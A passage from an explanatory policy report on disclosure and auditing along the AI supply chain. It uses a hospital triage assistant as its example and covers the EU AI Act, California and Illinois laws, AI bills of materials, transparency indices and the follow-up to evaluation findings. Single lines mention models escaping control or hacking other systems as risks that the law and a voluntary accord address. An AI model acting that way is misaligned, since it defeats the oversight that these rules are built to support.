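FlashProve is a prototype, and the triage vendor's cloud service would have to adopt something like it before the hospital could demand proofs. Until then, the hospital will learn about a new model only if the cloud service tells the vendor and the vendor tells the hospital.

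## What each company in the chain should disclose

To answer the hospital's questions, the triage vendor needs information from the cloud service, the model's developer and the companies that supplied the data. It makes more sense to work out which company holds each piece of information and who needs it than to share a mass of unsorted documents, which, as O'Neill argued, wouldn't help.

### What the hospital needs to know

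| Information | Who should tell whom | What it would mean for the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin and rights | Data supplier to developer or vendor, then a summary to the hospital | Where the medical records came from, who labelled them, and whether the supplier had the right to sell them |
| Computing and hosting | Cloud service to vendor, vendor to hospital | Who runs the model, in which country, and whether they keep patients' messages |
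| Model version and known limits | Developer to cloud service and vendor, vendor to hospital | The exact version, and that it does worse on very short messages |
| Test results with conditions | Developer to vendor, vendor to hospital | How many urgent cases the assistant missed, out of how many, and who chose them |
| Changes made in adaptation | Vendor to hospital | What data the vendor used for fine-tuning, and the score above which the assistant flags a patient |
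| Later updates | Developer to cloud service, vendor and hospital in turn | What will change, and on what date |
| Incidents | Hospital to vendor and developer, then to other customers | That the assistant has been giving some patients too low a priority |

A company that discloses a test result should also disclose the test conditions, because they can change what the result means. Suppose the vendor reports that the assistant missed 27 of 1,500 urgent cases, or 1.8%. If the vendor left out 100 other urgent cases because their records were incomplete, and the assistant would have missed 20 of those, the miss rate for all urgent cases is 47 in 1,600, or about 2.9%.

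News of an update is most useful before the update happens, because otherwise the hospital will use the new version on patients before checking it. If the cloud service runs the old and new versions side by side for a month, the hospital can test the new one on the 149 urgent cases its doctors have already judged. That takes a few minutes, whereas judging a new set would take about 50 hours of doctors' time. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on those cases, because doing so would soon make the comparison unreliable.

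The vendor has to report incidents to the developer and its cloud partners, and they have to warn everyone else who uses the model, because they are better placed than the vendor to do so.

### Who should see what

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, recommends that companies choose how to share information according to how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, share more sensitive ones privately with customers, and give the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted third party. Auditors should be a separate, fourth audience.

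Companies should publish the facts that are the same for every customer, such as the model's version, its intended uses and its main test results, so that they don't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Publication also lets outsiders see false claims and dispute them. For example, a researcher may have seen a model fail at something its developer calls a strength.

The next company in the chain needs more detail because it has to build a safe product from what it buys. The vendor needs to know where the model fails and when it will change. Some of this information could help attackers, so the developer can reasonably ask for confidentiality, as long as the vendor may still tell the hospital anything that affects patients.

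Auditors need to see the evidence behind these statements, including failed tests and sometimes the training data, under the confidential arrangements described earlier. Unless someone outside the company sees the original records, nobody can tell whether its summaries are fair.

Regulators need reports of incidents and serious security flaws because they can compare reports from several companies and order one of them to act. For example, if three hospitals each had one unexplained death, they might not suspect the software, but a regulator that heard about all three deaths could look for a common cause.

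### What EU law requires

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Its duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. A developer must:

1. write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
2. give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
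3. adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The authorities can see the most information. Their version covers the model's training and testing and its evaluation results, according to an outline of Annex XI by the law firm Taylor Wessing. They request it through the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

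The triage vendor is entitled to less. *Annex XII* lists the minimum a developer must tell companies that build on its model, including the release date, architecture, size, licence, permitted uses, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't include test results, known failures or advance notice of updates. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give these companies a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the vendor could argue that it should be told about known failures. But it might have to make that argument, whereas the AI Office can simply ask for the test results. It seems the vendor should have easier access than the AI Office, since the vendor is trying to build a safe product.

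The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, puts these requirements into a standard form. The form shows whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The amount of computing used in training, for instance, goes only to the authorities. Companies that sign the transparency chapter also promise to answer downstream providers' reasonable requests for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The triage vendor should use this promise to ask for test results and known failures. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

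Developers write the public summary of training content using a template from the AI Office. They name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the website domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content, or fewer if the company is small. They describe licensed, user and synthetic data (data that another model generated) in more general terms. A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had copied its website. But the hospital couldn't find out whether the vendor's 1,500 test cases were in the training data, because the template doesn't cover individual documents.

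Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write either set of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A vendor that builds on an open model may therefore get no documents, but it can examine the model itself and keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

*Article 25* requires the vendor of a high-risk system and each supplier of its models, tools, services or components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. This must be enough for the vendor to comply with the Act, but the article doesn't specify what would be enough. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies wouldn't have to use them.

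Article 25 is more specific about cases where someone turns another company's ordinary AI product into a high-risk one, as the vendor would if it repackaged a general chatbot for triage. Since the July 2026 amendments, the chatbot's provider must share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. However, any provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

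Article 25 is one of the Act's high-risk rules, so it probably won't apply to the triage assistant until August 2028.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. A vendor that only fine-tunes someone else's model wouldn't normally qualify. The law places extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

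*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can put all of this in its system card.

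The hospital would learn little about missed patients from these reports. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If an assistant missed 300 urgent patients in a year, one at a time, those failures wouldn't meet this definition.

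The same limit applies to incident reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But an ordinary triage error isn't a critical safety incident, and reports to the emergency office are exempt from the state's public records law.

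AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, covers training data. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers of generative AI that is available to the public must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets on 12 topics. These include:

- the sources or owners of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- the types of data and roughly how much there is
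- whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information
- when the developer collected it and first used it
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* counts fine-tuning as training, so it can apply to companies further down the chain. If the triage vendor sold its assistant in California, it might have to publish a summary of its own medical data. The law's definition of "members of the public" leaves out a hospital's medical staff, so a tool for nurses alone would probably be exempt, but one that patients use might not be.

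### Links that the rules miss

| Information | EU AI Act | SB 53 and AB 2013 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin and rights | Public summary; type and origin to the vendor | Public high-level summary | Whether the vendor's test cases were in the training data |
| Computing and hosting | Written agreement between vendor and cloud service | Nothing | What the developer must tell the cloud service |
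| Version and known limits | Documentation for the vendor | Release date, languages, intended uses | A clear duty to list known failures |
| Test results | Results to authorities; accuracy to the hospital | Catastrophic-risk summaries from large developers | Ordinary test results from developer to vendor |
| Adaptation | Vendor's technical file and instructions for the hospital | Fine-tuning data, if the public uses the product | A way for the vendor to learn which safeguards it has weakened |
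| Later updates | Up-to-date documentation | New report after a substantial change | A clear duty to give notice before a change |
| Incidents | Serious incidents to authorities | Critical safety incidents to the state | Warnings to other products built on the same model |

Disclosure is hardest to arrange between companies that have no contract with each other. The vendor pays the cloud service, which has its own contract with the developer. Schnurr points out that Article 25 mentions only agreements between the vendor and its suppliers, and that a vendor can't sign an agreement with a company it has no relationship with or can't identify. He recommends passing information along existing contracts, so the vendor would ask the cloud service and the cloud service would ask the developer. This is practical because no company would have to find and negotiate with every other company in the chain.

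But a chain of contracts works only if every contract includes the necessary promise. Schnurr would limit the duty in Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and he acknowledges that the article barely covers suppliers further back in the chain. If the cloud service never asked the developer for notice of updates, the vendor would have no right to it either. CERRE's project had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. They aren't responsible for the paper's conclusions, but Microsoft sells cloud access to AI models and would benefit from a narrow duty.

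Some suppliers don't know they are in the chain. If the triage assistant looked up drug interactions on a website while assessing a patient, the website's answer could affect the patient's place in the queue without the website's owner knowing. Schnurr considers it an open question whether Article 25 covers such services. Only the vendor can realistically deal with this risk, by recording what the assistant looks up and testing what happens when the website is wrong or unavailable.

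A contract can fill many of these gaps. It could require the vendor to give the hospital 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its settings, and let the hospital refuse any update it hasn't tested. The vendor can promise this only if the cloud service has promised it the same, so the hospital should ask to see the cloud service's promise before signing.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both originally covered ordinary software and have since added fields for AI.

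A shortened CycloneDX entry for the triage assistant, with invented details, might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "triage-model",
      "version": "3.1",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "rented-base-model",
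            "version": "2026-08-14"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "records-a" }]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            {
              "type": "urgent cases missed",
              "value": "0.018",
              "slice": "adults writing in English"
            }
          ]
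        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "records-a",
      "name": "emergency-records",
      "version": "2025-11"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" lines show which version of a rented model the vendor used to make its own. The "datasets" line points to the medical records described at the end, and "performanceMetrics" gives the miss rate and the patients it applies to. A full file would also list the ordinary software around the model.

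A bill of materials helps when someone finds a fault in a shared component. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe security flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of other programs. Many organisations had no list of which of their products contained it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board. A hospital with 60 AI products could face the same problem if someone found a dangerous fault in a popular model. With a bill of materials for each product, the hospital could search for the model's name in seconds instead of writing to 60 vendors.

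The US Food and Drug Administration already requires a software bill of materials for new medical devices that can connect to the internet, but that requirement doesn't cover training data. Neither the EU rules nor the California laws described above require an AI bill of materials.

Nothing in the file proves that its contents are true. The vendor could measure a miss rate of 0.06 and enter 0.018, or leave out a dataset it had no right to use, and the file would still be valid. A digital signature would show who issued the file and that nobody had altered it since, but not whether the vendor's statements were true.

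Anyone who has a copy of a component can check part of the list. CycloneDX can include a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes. A tester can recalculate the hash and compare. This works for an open model that the vendor has downloaded, but the triage vendor rents its model, so it has no file to check and can only copy the version name the cloud service gave it. Proofs such as FlashProve could eventually show that the listed model produced the answers the hospital receives.

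### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what developers make public. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT give a company one point for each of 100 topics on which it discloses enough about its main model. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 34 topics cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, who compiled the other six from public information.

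| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, followed by the much smaller companies Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral scored lower, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The swings in the average are partly due to changes in method. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 topics. In 2025, the researchers replaced many of the topics and made some harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

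But some of the decline is real. Only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed earlier. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, didn't publish its training compute, energy use or carbon emissions in 2025, though it had in 2024. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while those of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by 6 or less.

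Besides training data and computing, companies disclosed least about how people use their models and what effects the models have. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap is the contamination problem from the hospital's first questions, and it affects every published score a buyer might rely on. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

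The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses. They may score higher because business customers ask more questions and can switch suppliers. With so few companies, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason for hospitals to ask their suppliers questions.

A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe or its statements accurate. The scores are also getting old. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and all of these have successors. They date from before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so they can't show whether those laws have changed what companies disclose.

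### Trade secrets

Developers object mainly that disclosure gives competitors valuable knowledge. A company might spend millions finding out which data makes a model better at medicine. If it had to publish the answer, rivals could copy it for free, and fewer companies would do the research.

xAI, the developer of Grok, has taken this objection to court. In December 2025, it sued to block AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* reports the filing). It argues that even a partial list of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak.

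California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. The state assembly member who wrote the bill wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it got from other people.

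In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (order quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)*). xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, one of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, and developers still have to comply. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, but a broad ruling for xAI could discourage other states from passing disclosure laws.

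The summaries published so far under AB 2013 don't seem to reveal much. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and that xAI's is similar. According to the law firm ECJ, the legislature replaced a stricter duty to describe each dataset with a "high-level summary" because detailed descriptions might let competitors work out what a developer had used. The firm also asks whether a list of sources that doesn't say who supplied what would satisfy the law. If it would, both the trade-secret objection to the law and the claim that it helps people compare systems are weak.

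The objection has little force against most of what the hospital needs, though it is stronger against detailed public lists of data. The model's version number isn't secret, and knowing that a model handles short messages badly doesn't let a vendor's customers copy it. A developer could also publish the percentage of test questions that appeared in its training data without revealing where the data came from. IBM disclosed enough to score 95 points and still sells its models, although a company with less advanced models may have fewer secrets that rivals want.

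When information really is secret, a company can show it to an auditor or regulator instead of publishing it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In the EU, Schnurr finds that Article 25 gives suppliers no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the vendor. He suggests that official guidance could allow it.

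### Security, unread documents and small firms

Disclosure can also help attackers. A bill of materials shows them which components to study, and a list of a model's weaknesses could show them how to abuse it. This is a good reason to fix a serious flaw before describing it in public, but the model's developer should still tell any vendor whose product depends on the model. Attackers may find the flaw anyway, and the vendor can't protect patients from a problem it doesn't know about.

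Patients won't read about a model's training data carefully, but the hospital's safety officer can read for them. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students were offered membership of an invented social network, and 98% missed a clause in its terms that required them to give up their first-born child. The safety officer might need only one page that lists the version, the known failures, the latest test and any changes. Software can compare a new bill of materials with the old one and list the differences. Longer documents can stay available for the occasional researcher or journalist who wants them.

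Paperwork, like assessment fees, burdens small firms most. SB 53 limits its heaviest duties to large developers, but AB 2013 has no size threshold. A two-person company that releases a chatbot in California therefore has to cover the same 12 topics as OpenAI, though its answers may be shorter if it used only one dataset.

Good public documents can save work. Suppose 200 vendors build on the same model and each sends the developer 30 questions. The developer would have to answer 6,000. If 25 of the questions have the same answer for every vendor, the developer could publish those answers once and answer the other five separately for each vendor, for a total of 1,025 answers. The vendors, many of them small, would also spend less time asking. Standard forms save work too, because a different questionnaire from every customer could overwhelm a small supplier.

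### Why testers and documents need each other

Testers without documents have to guess where to look. Suppose the developer knows that its model does badly on messages of fewer than ten words, and 3% of the hospital's urgent patients write that little. The assistant misses 30% of those patients and 1% of all the others. Its overall miss rate is:

0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 1.9%

The vendor's claim of fewer than 2 in 100 would be true, and a tester could confirm it without finding the problem. A random sample of 149 urgent cases would include only four or five very short messages, and one or two misses among them might look like bad luck. But about 150 of the hospital's urgent patients write such messages each year, and the assistant would miss about 45 of them. If the developer had disclosed the weakness, the tester could have deliberately chosen 50 short messages and expected about 15 misses,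 which would be hard to overlook.

Disclosures are also hard to believe if nobody checks them, but a tester doesn't have to check everything. Suppose the vendor's documents contain 40 testable statements, and three are false. A tester who checks 10 at random has about a 59% chance of finding at least one false statement, and checking 20 raises the chance to about 88%. The vendor can't know in advance which statements the tester will pick, so it has a reason to get all 40 right.

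## What the new audit laws require, and whether findings lead to action

A finding that the triage assistant misses 6 urgent patients in 100 protects no one until someone acts on it. The vendor could fix the assistant, the hospital could switch it off, or a regulator could order either step. During 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on outside assessment of AI, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The laws and the accord deal mostly with who will look for problems, and much less with what happens once someone finds one. None of them requires the triage vendor to have its product tested.

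### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House had passed the same text 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York had already passed laws on the safety of frontier models, but Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws otherwise very similar.

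From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. California already requires a similar plan, but Illinois adds a requirement that each developer hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

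The Act takes effect in stages, so law firms' summaries of it can seem to conflict when they don't. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives 2027 as the starting date for most provisions, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* stresses that many of the substantive duties begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lays out the stages most clearly: the duties to file a disclosure statement with the state and to protect whistleblowers start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

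The firms also differ on what the auditor checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but the Act limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the developer's framework, the report it publishes with each new model, and its public statements about risk. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant even if it had reported an incident late, unless the developer had committed in its framework to reporting on time.

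The auditor's main job is to check whether a developer does what it said it would do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. If it released a model without that test, the auditor should report a material deviation. If it ran a weak test, the auditor might have nothing to report, because the Act requires developers to describe their own danger thresholds but doesn't set any. A developer could choose a threshold that no model will reach for years and still pass. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness, although under the Act the public can at least read the framework and object to it.

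Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting frontier safety specialists. An accounting firm could probably meet that condition by hiring a few. Section 10 doesn't set up a body to approve auditors or inspect their work.

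The Act requires the developer to provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes months later.

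The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. But Section 10 sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

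The state's Attorney General can enforce the Act with penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary from the software reseller Carahsoft, puts the maximum at $3 million per violation. The smallest company that the audit duty covers has revenue of about $500 million a year, so it takes in $3 million in just over two days.

### California

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026. Legislators rewrote it several times, so older articles are a poor guide to it. An early draft had the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models, and later drafts gave the supervising role to a new state commission. The enacted law includes neither arrangement, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

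It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". The agency will designate these organisations for their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. It must also convene working groups on standards and procedures and report their findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation will send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting at least 12 months after its designation.

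The digest of California's enacted law lists no duty for developers to use the organisations the state designates, no right for those organisations to examine a model, and no consequence if they find something wrong. California is therefore preparing to approve assessors without requiring developers to use them, while Illinois is creating demand for auditors but does not approve them. A developer in Illinois could choose an auditor that California had designated, and its customers might well prefer that, but neither state has linked the two schemes.

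A companion bill, AB 1405, concerns a state register of AI auditors. Some earlier drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed, and would have required the state to decide when to suspend or end an auditor's registration. The digest of the enacted law no longer includes that condition, and it refers to designated organisations instead of registered ones. For a hospital, the most useful information in any register would be which auditors had been removed, because removal for careless work would be a strong warning. A listing alone is weak evidence of quality if any firm can join.

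### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should establish:

1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
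2. an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also summarizes the accord's terms as self-policing by AI firms.

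The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies. According to Stan's list, each company should form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

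The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. This may be harmless if they spend January preparing, but it also lets companies write the audit criteria after they have hired the auditor.

The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't say who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter requirements, so there is reason to be cautious about her remedies, which include accreditation. But her criticism is sound, because a company could hire almost any outside firm and say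 it had met the deadline.

The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Organisations that assess AI; no developer has to use them | The six companies that signed |
| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Organisations the state designates | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined |
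| What is audited | Whether the developer follows Section 10, including its own framework | The risks of AI systems and models | Whether the company's controls work |
| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, under security rules | None listed in the digest | No published terms |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Annual reports to the agency and the legislature | Reports to a board committee |
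| After a bad result | Possible civil penalties for breaking the Act | Nothing listed in the digest | The company and its board should fix the problem |

The accord is the only one of the three that directly calls for companies to fix what an auditor finds, but nobody outside the company can enforce it. Illinois could in principle accept a federal rule in place of its own law only if that rule required equivalent independent audits. The accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

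### How often companies respond in public

The most thorough count of what happens after outside evaluations is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and then narrowed them down.

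| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate public response | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. It is fair to hold developers to this standard because they wrote it, but it leaves out harms that the frameworks ignore, probably including most missed patients.

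The researchers set their criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to pick findings to suit a conclusion. They then looked for a specific mitigation for each significant finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. OpenAI's fix for the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent seems to be the kind of response they had in mind. For 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%), they found no response that was both specific and proportionate.

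Governments did little more. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action. This is less surprising given that neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release.

### What a missing response can mean

The 86% figure measures what companies have published, not what they have done. A company might fix a flaw quietly because describing it would help attackers, or because its lawyers don't want it to admit the flaw existed. It might remove the flaw along with many others in its next round of training, without crediting whoever reported it. It might already have found the problem itself. Some findings may have been wrong, or concerned a model the company was about to retire. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute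 and verify.

The study's data don't show what share of the 179 significant findings companies dealt with. Assuming all 25 public responses worked, the share would be 14% if companies silently fixed none of the other 154 problems, 57% (102 findings) if they fixed half, and 100% if they fixed all of them. The true figure could be below 14%, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

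The study also covers only published reports, so it can't count findings that developers kept private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper about evaluators who work inside developers, explains that a developer can use an exit clause in the evaluators' contracts to keep adverse findings from the public, who then learn only that a review took place.

Retesting would settle much of the uncertainty. Researchers could draw 60 of the 154 findings at random and repeat the tests on the developers' current models, which would estimate the share of flaws still unfixed to within about 10 percentage points. They would need to reword the published questions, because a developer may have trained its newer models on them.

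A retest wouldn't show why a flaw had disappeared, since models change for many reasons. To find out, researchers would need to know when the tester told the developer, what the developer decided, and which version included the change. Developers could give these records in confidence to a shared reporting organisation like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed. An experiment would provide better evidence. Testers could report a randomly chosen half of their minor findings immediately and the other half three months later, then see whether developers fixed the first half sooner. They couldn't ethically delay reports of dangerous flaws.

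When developers fix faults without disclosing it, buyers can't tell which developers fix their faults. A hospital choosing between two assistants built on different developers' models therefore has no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

A finding can still be useful if the developer ignores it. A hospital that reads about a miss rate of 6 in 100 can refuse to buy the product. The study counted responses by companies and governments, not by customers, so it may understate what evaluations achieve. But customers can reject a product because of a finding only if they see the finding and have an alternative to buy.

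### What has to follow a finding

The Belfer Center study compares the accountability of AI evaluators with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. For the triage assistant, these would mean a duty to respond, a deadline, a retest, publication and a penalty.

Vendors should be able to meet the duty to respond by fixing the fault, withdrawing the product, or explaining in writing why they disagree. Auditors make mistakes, so forcing companies to accept every finding would sometimes make products worse. Epic, for example, publicly disagreed with the study of its sepsis tool, and readers could weigh its reply against the results.

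Without a deadline, a vendor can promise to fix the fault and never do it. The hospital might demand extra checks by nurses on the first day and a repaired version within 30 days. Deadlines for frontier models also have to be short, because a developer that takes a year to respond may be fixing a model that few people still use.

Someone other than the vendor should do the retest, using new cases, because a vendor can adjust its product until it passes the old ones. A report of a successful retest should also include any earlier failures, since a bad product may eventually pass by luck. Desai describes a new commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter, which suits frequently changing products better than a yearly visit.

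Publishing findings protects the vendor's other customers, who may be using a product with the same fault without knowing it. Readers also need the company's reply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours letting outsiders examine both an assessment's findings and the developer's response, and argues that detailed reports help readers judge whether a proposed remedy is adequate. Developers can accept such openness voluntarily, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

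To give a developer a financial reason to act on an audit finding, the expected penalty has to exceed what the developer saves by ignoring it. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution after honest audits partly because the regulator could close them. Suppose a frontier developer would lose $20 million in sales by delaying a model to fix a flaw, and has a 50% chance of paying a $3 million fine if it releases the model without the fix. The expected fine is $1.5 million, too little to justify the delay. The developer might still fix the flaw to protect its reputation or because its staff insist.

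| Duty | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the finding | Partly: the auditor explains deviations and may recommend changes, but the developer needn't answer | No | Yes, but voluntary |
| Meet a deadline | For publishing the report, not for fixing the problem | No | No |
| Have the fix retested | Only through the next yearly audit | No | No |
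| Publish the finding | Yes, with redactions | No, only general annual reports | No |
| Pay a penalty | Yes, for breaking the Act | No | No |

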